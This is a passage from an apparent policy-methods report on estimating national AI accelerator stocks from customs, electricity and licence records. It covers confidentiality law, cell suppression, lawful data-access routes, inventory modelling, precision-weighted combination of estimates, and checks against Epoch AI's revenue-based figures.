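Federal law protects critical energy infrastructure information, such as engineering details that could help someone attack the grid. A study showing which substations would fail if a 300 MW data centre suddenly disconnected could qualify. The rule doesn't cover information that only gives a facility's general location, and a list of projects by county and megawatts usually doesn't qualify either. Utilities that keep such lists private are mostly protecting their customers' business secrets.

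Air permits are more open because the Clean Air Act doesn't let companies keep emissions data secret. Regulators need to know a generator's size and how long it may run to calculate its permitted emissions, so that information is usually public even when the developer has hidden the name of the company that will use the building.

Local officials often know the customer's name but have agreed not to disclose it. Developers commonly ask county and city officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before discussing a project. A typical agreement covers the customer's name and the planned use of power and water. It may also require officials to warn the developer about any records request so that the developer can object.

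Such an agreement is only a contract and can't override a state's public records law, but it can cause long delays. In 2021 *The Oregonian* asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres used. The city called the figure a trade secret and sued to keep it private. It gave up after about a year, and the records showed Google was using more than a quarter of the city's water. An analyst requesting a site's electricity records from a city-owned utility could face the same argument.

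Local nondisclosure agreements also make duplicate projects harder to find, because officials who have signed them can't discuss the projects with officials in other counties. State agencies that haven't signed one, such as the air regulator, are often a better source.

### Other countries

European law separates statistics from other uses much as CIPSEA does. Under Regulation 223/2009, statistical offices may use confidential data that they collect for European statistics only for that purpose, unless the respondent agrees to another use. The EU's database of data centres falls outside this system. The 2024 regulation that set up the reporting keeps each site's figures from the public, so researchers see only national and European totals. The officials who run the scheme can see the figures for each site and could use them to design efficiency standards, for example.

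In Britain, a tax or customs official who discloses information about an identifiable company can go to prison for up to two years under the Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005. But a separate law lets the tax authority publish importers' names, and each month it lists them with their addresses and the eight-digit codes of the goods they imported. So anyone can find out which companies brought servers into Britain in a given month, which is impossible with official American data.

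The British list has no values or quantities. A company that imported one server looks the same as one that imported 10,000, and the code doesn't separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The list works best as a source of names to search for in planning and company records.

Article 12 of Taiwan's Customs Act requires customs officers to keep declarations confidential, with exceptions for some government bodies. Taiwanese officials could compare a server maker's declarations with its export permits, but foreign researchers have to work from totals.

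China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies in China to get official approval before they give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A Chinese cloud company would need this approval even if it wanted to send American investigators its import declarations to prove that it had received its chips under a licence.

### When a total gives a company away

Statistical agencies also have to withhold totals that would reveal one company's figures. This practice, called cell suppression, is a serious problem for measuring AI compute because a few companies own so much of it.

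Suppose four companies run data centres in the north of a state. They use 700,000, 150,000, 30,000 and 20,000 MWh a year, for a total of 900,000 MWh. If the agency publishes the total, the second-largest company can subtract its own use:

900,000 − 150,000 = 750,000

It now knows that its big rival uses at most 750,000 MWh, which is only 7% above the true figure. A common test, called the p% rule, prevents this. The agency subtracts the two largest companies from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than a set percentage of the largest company's figure. At 15%, the calculation is:

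900,000 − 700,000 − 150,000 = 50,000

0.15 × 700,000 = 105,000

The remainder is too small, so the agency withholds the northern total. It then has to withhold another region's total as well, or readers could calculate the missing one from the state total:

| Region | Actual use (MWh) | Published |
|---|---|---|
| North | 900,000 | Withheld |
| Centre | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| South | 500,000 | Withheld |
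| State | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The south may have passed the test easily, with five companies using 100,000 MWh each, but its figure is withheld only to protect the north's. Readers can still calculate that the two regions together used 1.4 million MWh. In the electricity example above, 700,000 MWh implied 68,000 H100s, so under the same assumptions the two regions could have about 136,000. But readers can't tell that about 87,000 of these would be in the north.

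A total covering only two companies always fails to keep their figures confidential, because each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved for China came from Nvidia and AMD alone, so AMD could subtract its own approvals and learn Nvidia's. Figures for a single chip model are even harder to publish because each model has only one maker. A count of H200s, for example, would directly reveal Nvidia's figure for that model.

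National totals are much safer to publish. Suppose the five largest operators account for 30%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5% of the country's AI electricity use. Subtracting the two largest leaves 45% of the total, ten times the 4.5% that the test requires. EIA could therefore publish a national figure for AI servers even though five companies use 90% of the electricity. A figure for Louisiana would be much harder to publish once Meta's data centre there is running, because Meta might account for nearly all of it.

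Trade statistics usually follow a looser rule, known as passive confidentiality. The Census Bureau and most of its foreign counterparts publish a total even if one company dominates it, unless that company asks them not to. Some countries then move the hidden trade to a catch-all code or an unnamed country. If a cloud company made such a request, recorded server imports could fall sharply even though actual imports had not changed. An analyst who sees a sudden drop should check the statistical office's list of suppressed codes before concluding that companies have stopped buying.

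More detailed codes, such as one for servers above a minimum TPP, would make such requests more likely, because in some months a single buyer might account for all the imports from a smaller supplier country. CBP would still have the full data, and the Census Bureau could publish the total for all countries.

Suppressed figures also bias any sum of the published ones. The regions most likely to be suppressed are those where one AI campus uses most of the power, so adding up the published regions would count ordinary data centres fairly well but miss much of the AI compute. It is safer to subtract the published regions from the national total, which gives a combined figure for the suppressed ones.

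## Obtaining the records lawfully

Most confidentiality rules restrict what an agency may publish, which leaves several lawful ways to learn more than the published totals show. This table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest:

| Route | Who decides | What the analyst gets | What can become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published tables | Nobody | Totals by product, region or utility | Everything |
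| Custom aggregates | The agency | Totals split in a new way | Everything the agency supplies |
| Freedom of information request | The agency, then the courts | Existing documents, with confidential parts removed | Everything the agency releases |
| Secure access to microdata | A statistical agency | Individual companies' answers | Results that identify no company |
| Agreement between agencies | Both agencies | Whole files, for officials only | Usually totals |
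| National-interest determination | The Commerce Secretary | Licence files or export declarations | Whatever the Secretary releases |
| Committee request | A committee's chair or senior minority member | Any licence file, for the committee | Confidential details only if the full committee agrees |
| New legislation | Congress and the president | Whatever the law specifies | Whatever the law specifies |

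### Routes open to anyone

Federal agencies have to keep a public inventory of their data, which can show researchers which files exist before they request them. FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026) reported that several inventory requirements were due at the end of September. The inventories may still have gaps. Ma (2026), in *State of the Evidence Act in 2026*, found that only six of 24 large agencies had a current open data plan in late October.

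Analysts should also save a dated copy of every table they use. The Congressional Research Service's *Availability of Federal Data* (2026) notes that the law on Data.gov, the federal data catalogue, doesn't specify whether agencies may remove datasets, and that news outlets reported apparent removals in January 2025.

The Census Bureau can produce special tables for customers who pay for them, as long as the tables don't reveal any company's data. A useful table would show imports under 8471.50, split by the January 2026 tariff headings to separate H200 and MI325X servers from the rest. The bureau might have to withhold figures for some months or countries, and a new ban on certain privacy protection methods leaves it fewer ways to avoid this. Its officials conceded in August that the ban would stop them publishing some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field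 Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

BIS can also publish totals. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Releases Licensing Data, Says It Revoked 8 Huawei-Related Licenses This Year* (2024) reports that BIS released its 2024 summary of China licensing after a request from the House Foreign Affairs Committee and gave the committee further data privately. An outside analyst has less influence than a committee but could ask for the same kind of summary.

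Anyone can file a freedom of information request without giving a reason, but an agency only has to search for existing records, not calculate new figures. A request for "the number of H100s in Malaysia" would fail unless an existing record contained that number. Licence files cannot be obtained this way, so it is better to request documents that explain the data, such as code lists and form instructions. Agencies must post records online once people have requested them three times, so these documents may already be available.

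### Working with individual answers

Researchers can sometimes see what each company reported if they work under the statistical agency's supervision. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* (2025) describes how this works for its confidential surveys:

1. The researcher looks for the data in a catalogue that the federal statistical agencies share.
2. The researcher applies through a common website, explaining why public data can't answer the question and listing any other data to link.
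3. If EIA approves, the researcher's employer signs a data access agreement.
4. Each team member completes confidentiality training, signs a non-disclosure agreement and affirms that they are a US citizen.
5. The team works at EIA's headquarters in Washington as temporary agents of the agency.

EIA expected only about 20 people a year to go through this process, each spending around five hours on the security paperwork. The citizenship requirement excludes many researchers who study AI compute.

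Once EIA has answers to its proposed data centre survey, a researcher could link them to air permits and other evidence about each site. The published results could not report on individual sites, but they could improve other people's estimates. For example, the electricity formula uses an average load between 0.5 and 0.9, which makes the highest chip count 1.8 times the lowest. If the survey supported a range of 0.65 to 0.75, that ratio would fall to about 1.15.

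The Census Bureau has similar arrangements for trade data. Its Longitudinal Firm Trade Transactions Database links customs transactions to the companies involved, and approved researchers can use it in secure research centres. The value per machine in each transaction could help separate AI servers from ordinary ones, replacing the assumed AI share of 60% to 90%. New data arrives slowly, so the database is better for testing the method than for estimating the current stock.

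### The Evidence Act and agreements between agencies

Government statisticians have a stronger claim to other agencies' files than outside researchers do. Under the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, usually called the Evidence Act, an agency must give a statistical agency any data it requests for developing evidence, "to the extent practicable". The U.S. Code lists two exceptions:

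- A law prohibits the sharing or the intended use so firmly that officials have no discretion.
- A law passed after the Evidence Act restricts the data and specifically cites this exception.

Neither exception seems to cover export licence files, because the U.S. Code gives BIS discretion to share them. The Census Bureau or EIA could therefore argue that BIS must hand over licensed quantities if it practicably can. Much stricter secrecy rules protect census business surveys, so EIA couldn't use the presumption to get the survey data.

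The presumption has been slow to take effect. Rother's *Presumption of Data Access for Statistical Agencies and Units* explains that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) must write rules that ensure timely access, list the laws that create exemptions and set up a transparent process for requests. GAO's *Expert Views on the Federal Statistical System* (2025) described these rules as forthcoming, more than six years after the law passed. In October 2025, the Data Foundation, a nonprofit, called OMB's data access regulations overdue. Without a list of exempting laws, two agencies' lawyers can read the same law differently and take months to resolve the disagreement.

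Agencies therefore still depend on negotiated agreements, often one per project. At a 2024 GAO forum, one participant said the Census Bureau was still negotiating with states over employment records after more than 25 years. The Department of Veterans Affairs, however, gets health department data for several programmes under a single agreement.

An agreement to share records for counting chips should state every planned use at the start, such as matching licences to export declarations and estimating the price per chip. In 1999 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) found that the Census Bureau had used tax data in ways the two agencies hadn't discussed and documented. Participants in a forum said this made the IRS reluctant to share more data.

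The Census Bureau is probably a better place than EIA to combine the files. It already holds the trade records, and a separate part of the law allows it, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to exchange identifiable business data.

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), which President Trump issued that March, also requires agencies to remove barriers to data sharing. It gives designated officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records, but only for finding waste, fraud and abuse, and only as far as existing law allows. The order could help an official who suspects importers of falsely claiming the data centre exemption from the chip tariff. It provides much weaker support for a general count of chips and can't override the confidentiality laws. The U.S. Congress's *H.R. 6749* (2025), a bill introduced that December, would write the order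 into statute.

### The Secretary's power and the committee's

The Commerce Secretary can release licence files and export declarations without publishing them in full. The regulation on CustomsMobile lets the Secretary limit who receives export declarations. The Secretary could therefore publish the number of chips shipped under licence to each country, or give the details to a few researchers under strict conditions. Either option depends on one political appointee, whose department also approves the licences.

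BIS must provide licence information if the chair of a congressional committee responsible for export controls, or the committee's senior member from the minority party, asks for it. Neither needs the Secretary's permission.

Publishing the information is harder. The law forbids a committee or its members to disclose what companies submitted in confidence unless the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the China figures in November 2026, its announcement said that the chairman had exercised his authority under the export control law, but didn't mention a decision by the full committee. If there was none, the law does not seem to have allowed the release, because the documents named buyers and quantities from licence applications.

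GAO can see the files too, but its staff may disclose confidential details only to Congress. A committee without its own statisticians could ask GAO to match licences to shipments and publish a national total.

### The 2025 law on licence reports

U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), an amendment, gives two committees some of this information without a request. The first annual report was due in August 2026. The reports must cover licence applications and give the date, location and result of BIS's end-use checks, which could help estimate how many chips go missing.

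The law exempts the details of each application and check from public disclosure, but not the aggregate statistics, so the statistics are a good target for a freedom of information request. They would still give an incomplete picture of chip sales, because the reports leave out most buyers and don't have to include chip numbers.

The reports may affect the records. Luciano Racco, a trade lawyer, told Export Compliance Daily that exporters might become more cautious about applying, since the reports could leak or attract attention from Congress. He also expected BIS to take longer over the applications that the reports cover. A fall in applications after 2025 could therefore partly reflect the law.

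Amending this law would be simpler than creating a new reporting system. Congress could require the reports to include the number and model of chips and to cover every licence for advanced accelerators. It could also require BIS to send the full data to the Census Bureau, which would end any argument over the Evidence Act. Where existing law clearly bars statisticians from seeing data, only legislation could give them access.

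### How Britain protects linked records

British statisticians have stronger powers. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority can ask a government department for data and report a refusal to Parliament. It can require other public bodies and all but small companies to supply data for official statistics. It could use this power to get a cloud company's chip inventory or a landlord's meter readings for each tenant.

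The act also lets public bodies share data with outside researchers, usually after removing names. Suppose researchers want to link companies' server imports to their electricity use. A common method separates the names from the figures:

1. The customs and electricity data holders each give every company a random reference number.
2. They send the names and reference numbers, without any figures, to a separate team.
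3. That team works out which reference numbers belong to the same company.
4. Researchers receive the figures and the matched numbers, but no names.

The Statistics Authority has to accredit the researchers and their project. The researchers normally work in a secure setting, where staff check every table before it leaves that setting. Anyone who unlawfully discloses the data can go to prison for up to two years.

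Removing names from the records works well when there are thousands of similar companies, but it works badly for AI compute, because a researcher who sees that one company imported 100,000 accelerators and used 1.2 million MWh can probably guess which company it is. The act requires that nobody could reasonably be expected to work out a company's identity from the data, so the largest sites might have to be left out. The Office for National Statistics would be better placed to produce the national total, because its own staff can work with identifiable data.

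### Statisticians or enforcers?

A government that wants to link these records has to decide who will hold them. One option is a statistical unit, perhaps in the Census Bureau, that sees every company's data and publishes only totals. Another is a security or regulatory office such as BIS, which can act on what it finds.

The main advantage of a statistical unit is that companies have less to fear from it. OMB's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024) requires such units to keep responses confidential and use them only for statistics. The unit would also publish a figure regularly, along with its method. But it couldn't give BIS a company's name, even if the company had imported 20,000 accelerators and, according to its confidential survey answers, used only enough electricity for 5,000.

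A statistical unit could also come under political pressure, since a high estimate of smuggling would embarrass the administration responsible for export controls. Wolfers (2026) argues in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics* that rules introduced in August 2026 removed a ban on suppressing completed findings for political reasons. Money and staffing are also problems. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that statistical agencies had substantially fewer staff than in early 2025 and significant leadership gaps.

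BIS could investigate the 15,000 missing accelerators because it can demand records from anyone subject to the export control law, issue subpoenas and inspect the goods. These powers make it much better at finding out whether a discrepancy comes from smuggling, goods held in a warehouse or a typing error.

But companies that expect punishment have a reason to hide chips from BIS. Suppose a country has 1 million accelerators, of which 100,000 serve customers who need a licence and don't have one. If operators hid half of those, an enforcement office's national total would be only 5% too low, but its estimate of unlicensed use, the activity it most wants to find, would be 50% too low. The office might also keep its results secret, so outsiders couldn't check them.

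Officials may later use pooled data for other purposes. POGO, a watchdog group, argues that the 2025 data-sharing order enables deportations at the expense of privacy. That dispute concerns personal data, but a company that submits a chip inventory for safety research could reasonably worry that officials would use it in a tax or antitrust case.

The government can use most of the records for both enforcement and statistics. BIS already has the licence files and can use export declarations, so giving copies to the Census Bureau wouldn't weaken enforcement. If the Census Bureau reported that exporters had shipped far fewer chips than their licences allowed, BIS could repeat the comparison and identify the companies itself. Only answers that companies gave under a pledge of purely statistical use would have to stay with the statisticians. Identifiable data should therefore flow from BIS to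 the Census Bureau and not back. The Census Bureau should also announce its publication dates in advance, so that outsiders would notice if someone suppressed a result.

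## Combining the records into one estimate

Customs files show how many chips arrive in a year, and electricity files show how much power the installed chips draw. To compare the two, an analyst has to use the yearly arrivals to estimate how many chips are installed.

### From yearly flows to a stock

Statistical offices have the same problem with lorries and machine tools, because they know roughly what companies buy each year but not what they own. Most use the perpetual inventory method. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians, describes a stock as "cumulated flows of investment, corrected for retirement and efficiency loss". Efficiency loss hardly matters for accelerators, since an H100 runs about as fast in its fourth year as in its first. That leaves:

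stock at end of year = stock at start + imports + domestic output − exports − retirements

Suppose a country retires 10% of its opening stock each year and needs three months to install a chip after it arrives. A third of each year's net arrivals (imports plus domestic output minus exports) come in the last quarter, so those chips are not yet installed on 31 December.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
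|---|---|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 20,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| + Imports | 45,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| + Domestic output | 0 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| − Exports | 3,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| − Retirements | 2,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Stock on 31 December | 60,000 | 120,000 | 246,000 |
| Waiting for installation | 14,000 | 22,000 | 46,000 |
| Installed | 46,000 | 98,000 | 200,000 |

The year 2 count has to start from all 60,000 chips, which include 46,000 installed and 14,000 waiting to be installed. Carrying forward only the installed chips would leave the other 14,000 out of every later estimate.

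Domestic output should include only accelerators made in the country. If a local factory builds servers around imported GPUs, those GPUs are already counted as imports.

The opening stock is often unknown. *Aggregate Capital Stock Estimations* (2017) estimates it with a standard shortcut, dividing the first year's investment by the sum of the growth rate and the retirement rate. It also takes the first year's investment from a trend line, in case that year was unusual. In the example, net arrivals grew by about 81% a year, so the shortcut without the trend line gives 42,000 ÷ (0.81 + 0.10), or about 46,000 chips instead of 20,000. The extra 26,000 would shrink to 19,000 by the end of year 3 and raise the installed total by just under 10%. When the stock is growing this fast, an error in the opening stock quickly becomes a smaller share of the total.

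### How long chips wait, and how long they last

The lag between sale and use matters more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that it lasts between half a quarter and two quarters, with a median of about one. In the example, a lag of half a quarter would give 223,000 installed chips, while a lag of two quarters would give about 163,000 if 60% of the year's net arrivals came in its second half. The effect is large because so much of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips sold at least three months earlier make up only about 76% of the total.

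Epoch AI's lag starts when the chip company books the sale, which can be before anyone has put the chip in a server. A server imported fully assembled is past that step, so the lag after import should usually be shorter. The cloud company CoreWeave once reported taking about three months after delivery to start earning money from its hardware, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025.

A single average lag can also mislead. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest go straight into use. Applying a one-year lag to all of them would give 108,000 installed chips at the end of year 3, but the true figure would be 154,000. Some chips also wait for reasons that a typical lag doesn't account for. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. A three-month lag would have counted them all as installed by spring.

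Retirement rates are harder to pin down, partly because sources measure different things:

- **Failure.** *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 30% a year, because GPUs in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. But Titan's operators replaced failed GPUs and ran the machine for nearly seven years. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2% to 5% a month, many of which needed repair by the vendor. If every failure were permanent and took out one accelerator, a cluster would lose between 22% and 46% of its chips in a year.
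- **Economic life.** Fortune (2026) describes an argument that AI hardware loses its value in about three years, while Amazon's chief executive puts the useful life at five to six. An owner who gives up on a chip may sell it to someone else in the same country, which leaves the national stock unchanged.
- **Removal from service.** This is the one the calculation needs, and there is little data on it. The blogger Goedecke notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, a chip from 2020.

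The OECD manual recommends a retirement profile in which few assets leave service in their first years and most leave around the average service life. If that life is five or six years, a country that bought most of its chips since 2023 should have retired almost none of them. The flat 10% rate in the example is then too high. A rate of zero would raise the installed total by 10%, and a rate of 30% would lower it by 17%. Whatever the rate, an analyst who counts replacement chips as imports has to count the failed chips they replace as retirements.

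Official statisticians haven't settled on depreciation and retirement assumptions for ordinary machinery either. Pionnier, Zinni and Baret (2024), in *Measuring Capital and Multi-factor Productivity*, found that using other G7 countries' assumptions would cut the American net capital stock by up to a third. Growth rates changed less, which is a reason to trust the trend in a chip estimate more than its level.

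### Weighting two estimates

The customs calculation gives 200,000 installed chips at the end of year 3. Suppose an estimate from electricity readings gives 150,000. Before averaging the two, the analyst should check that they refer to the same date. An estimate from December's readings would conflict with the customs figure, but one from the whole year's readings would be consistent with it, because the installed stock grew from 98,000 to 200,000 during the year and averaged about 149,000. In that case, averaging the two estimates would give a number that was wrong for both December and the year as a whole.

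Suppose the dates do match, and the standard errors on a log scale are 0.4 for customs and 0.3 for electricity. A log scale is useful here because errors in these estimates multiply (doubling the assumed price halves the count), and logs turn multiplication into addition. A standard error of 0.4 means the true value is probably within a factor of e^0.4, or about 1.5, of the estimate. The customs error has to include uncertainty in the price, the AI share, the lag and the retirement rate.

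| | Customs | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Standard error (log scale) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Range with about a two-thirds chance of including the truth | 134,000–298,000 | 111,000–202,000 |
| Precision (1 ÷ error²) | 6.25 | 11.11 |
| Weight (share of total precision) | 0.36 | 0.64 |

The analyst should next check whether the estimates are compatible. Their logs differ by 0.29, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5, so the gap is well within the expected error. If the customs estimate had been 600,000 chips, the gap would have been 2.8 standard errors. At least one estimate would then probably be badly wrong, and the analyst should look for the mistake instead of averaging.

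Since these two are compatible, the analyst averages their logs using the weights and converts back:

0.36 × ln(200,000) + 0.64 × ln(150,000) = 12.02

e^12.02 ≈ 166,000

The combined precision is 6.25 + 11.11 = 17.36, and the standard error is 1 ÷ √17.36 = 0.24. That gives a 90% range of about 112,000 to 247,000.

This range is too narrow if the customs and electricity estimates share an assumption. Both depend on the mix of chip generations. An analyst who thinks the fleet is older than it is will assume too low a price per chip in the customs estimate and too little power per chip in the electricity estimate, and will overcount the chips in both. The electricity estimate may even take its mix from customs delivery dates.

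Suppose the shared assumption adds an error of 0.2 to each estimate, already included in the 0.4 and 0.3. The combined error becomes:

√(0.24² + 2 × 0.36 × 0.64 × 0.2²) = 0.276

The 90% range widens to between 106,000 and 262,000. Adding more records that rely on the same mix can never bring the error below 0.2.

In the worst case, the second estimate is just the first in different units, as when an analyst converts the Berkeley laboratory's 176 TWh back into chips. Epoch AI's figure of about 30 GW for all the AI chips sold as of 2025 likewise deserves no weight as a check on chip sales, because it was calculated by multiplying those sales by each chip's rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover everything else that uses power.

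A better check is Epoch AI's pair of estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The estimate based on the company's disclosed power capacity was 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and the one based on its reported cloud spending was 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 384,000 and 506,000. Epoch AI used the power estimates instead of averaging because converting a year's spending into a year-end figure takes more assumptions. That is reasonable when one method is clearly better, though precision weighting would have changed the 2025 result by only about 2%.

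### Matching records that use different names

National totals can be combined without knowing which records belong to which building. Finding out why the totals differ usually requires that knowledge, and so does any estimate built up site by site. If the law allows the analyst to link the files, the records for one campus might look like this:

| Record | Name on it | What to match |
|---|---|---|
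| Land deed | Pine Hollow Holdings LLC | Parcel number |
| Air permit | Project Falcon | Address, parcel, generator capacity |
| Electricity account | The landlord | Service address, meter numbers |
| Customs entry | A server maker | Delivery address, date |
| Cloud customer file | An AI developer | Data centre's address, number of chips |

Each match can go wrong in its own way. A campus can have several meters, and utilities change the meter numbers when they replace the meters. The address on a customs entry may be that of a warehouse or head office rather than the campus.

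It helps to score possible matches instead of accepting or rejecting them by eye. Suppose a county has 40 large electricity accounts, and one of them belongs to the site on an air permit. Before comparing any other details, the odds that a given account is the match are 1 to 39. The percentages below are invented, but an analyst could estimate real ones from sites whose records are already matched.

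| Evidence | Chance if it is the same site | Chance if it is a different site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same parcel | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| Similar power capacity | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Different company names | 60% | 99% | 0.6 |

Multiplying the ratios gives 378, and dividing by 39 gives odds of about 9.7 to 1, or a 91% chance of a match. Ignoring the names would give 94%. A different name is very weak evidence against a match when developers routinely use shell companies. The multiplication assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent, so an address and a parcel number from the same form should count as one piece of evidence.

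Analysts count a site twice if they fail to match its records, but code names can lead them to the opposite error of merging separate sites and leaving a real one out of the count. Project Rainier is Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with data centres at more than one site. Epoch AI estimates that its Indiana campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. An analyst who merged every record containing "Rainier" could combine that campus with others.

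The master list should have one row per site, with separate columns for the landowner, the chips' owner and the user, and dates for each. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, the first Memphis data centre, from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The deal changed the user of more than 220,000 GPUs but not their location. A list with a single "company" column would either omit this change or count the GPUs twice, once under each company.

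Sometimes the size of a contract helps identify an unnamed tenant. CoreWeave's accounts attribute 72% of its 2025 revenue to "Customer A", and Epoch AI suggests that this is Microsoft, historically CoreWeave's main customer. Such an identification should stay marked as probable in the list.

### When the records disagree

Once the dates, units and coverage match, the direction of the remaining gap suggests what to test.

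| Pattern | Possible explanations | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| High imports, low power use | Chips in storage, unsold, re-exported or smuggled out; on-site generation; a declared value per chip higher than assumed | Warehouses, export declarations, turbine permits, invoices |
| High power use, few imports | Ordinary computing or cryptocurrency mining; domestic chips; imports under codes for parts; chips smuggled in or bought before the series began | Operator surveys, sellers' invoices, older trade data |
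| Rising imports, flat power use | New chips replacing old ones; slow installation | Scrap and second-hand sales, monthly meter readings |
| Licences far above shipments | Unused or multi-year licences | Export declarations with the licence number |
| Many permits, little power use | Empty buildings; speculative projects | Tenant contracts, site visits |
| Customers' chips exceed installed chips | Resellers counted twice; short rentals added together | Resellers' customer lists, chip-hours |

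Amazon is a recent case of high imports with low power use. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) summarises internal emails, seen by Business Insider, in which the company expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion a month after that. Some sites lacked the power to run them, so Amazon put racks in warehouses. At $45,000 per chip, $5 billion buys about 110,000 chips, which would need roughly 240 MW. Customs records would include all of these chips on arrival, but electricity records would miss the ones in storage. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks "best business practice".

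Chips can also sit idle for lack of customers. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Rental prices help distinguish this from a power shortage, because weak demand should push down the price of working chips, while a power shortage should keep it high.

A gap between two estimates is more likely to reflect a systematic error if it is always in the same direction. Epoch AI estimated the number of advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) that TSMC shipped in each quarter of 2025, and its estimates were all 4% to 13% higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis. Random errors would put all four quarters on the same side only one time in eight. Epoch AI suspects that the gap comes from its own assumption of a fixed price per wafer.

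An unexplained remainder can be informative. Epoch AI compared the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an accelerator, with the amount that four American chip designers used. It couldn't attribute 36% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 and 15% in the next quarter. Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling this memory before American export controls took effect in December 2024. But Epoch AI trusts its annual remainders more than its quarterly ones, which are sensitive to assumptions about timing. As with front-loaded imports, a gap that disappears over a full year was probably due to timing.

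### Publishing the result

For the imagined country, a usable statement would be:

> On 31 December of year 3, the country had about 170,000 installed accelerators (90% range: 110,000 to 260,000). The estimate combines customs data with December electricity readings. It excludes chips in storage, military sites and data centres below 1 MW. A revision in June will use final trade figures.

The figures are rounded because the method isn't precise enough to justify writing "166,000". If the estimate divides the chips among companies, it also has to specify whether those companies own the chips or use them.

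The list of exclusions should include small categories that the method sets to zero. Epoch AI, for example, counts zero sales for Nvidia data centre GPU models that are not on its list. The national statement could also give rough sizes for what it leaves out, such as the 46,000 chips counted as being in storage in the customs calculation.

A log of revisions should separate new data, corrected mistakes and changed methods. Epoch AI found that its Nvidia model had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing this pushed estimated H100 and H200 sales above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly, and the total hardly changed. Epoch AI was right to publish the correction, but it used Nvidia's disclosure to help set the new prices, so the disclosure is no longer an independent check on that total.

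British official statistics have a formal standard for administrative data. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Administrative Data Quality Assurance Toolkit* (2015), which the regulator updated in May 2026, sets out four areas of practice and four levels of assurance, from A0 (none) to A3 (comprehensive). A0 breaks the code of practice. For customs data on accelerators, A3 might involve:

| Area of practice | What the statistician would do |
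|---|---|
| How the data arise | Explain how brokers choose codes and when a tariff gives importers a reason to misdeclare |
| Communication with the supplier | Sign a written agreement with customs that includes notice of new codes |
| The supplier's own checks | Report what customs audits of import entries have found |
| The statistician's checks | Publish error measures and compare the result with another source, such as electricity |

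The required level can differ between areas, and it rises with the risk of error and the public interest in the figure. A national chip count would probably need A3 in every area, because the data are indirect and governments could base export controls on the result. An outside analyst can do most of the work described in the first and last rows, but only an official body is likely to get the written agreement and the audit findings.

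## Comparing the result with private estimates

Readers will compare an official chip count with the private figures they already use, most of which come from Epoch AI or market research firms. Those figures are estimated from chip companies' revenue, so they are a useful check on a count based on imports and electricity.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales in three steps:

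1. Take the revenue that Nvidia reports from computing products for data centres. It was $111.0 billion from February to October 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of it came from hardware.
2. Split each quarter's revenue by chip, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors.
3. Divide each chip's revenue by its estimated price. For 2025 the range is $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200.

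In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from Blackwells. At those prices it sold between 262,000 and 333,000 of them. The full model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from each range.

Nvidia's chief executive provided a rare check when he disclosed the company's total sales outside China through October 2025:

| | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's disclosure | Difference |
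|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper GPUs | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell GPUs | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |

The totals are close because the two errors nearly cancel. They cancel less well when measured in computing power, because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total is about 7% too low. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI used the disclosure to help set its prices. The revenue figures agree less closely. The chief executive put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, while Epoch AI's split implies about $126 billion.

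There is less evidence for other companies. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which earned about $20 billion from AI chips in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google probably accounted for 90% of this custom-accelerator revenue, or roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit to get a price of about $12,000 for the newest model, although one research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

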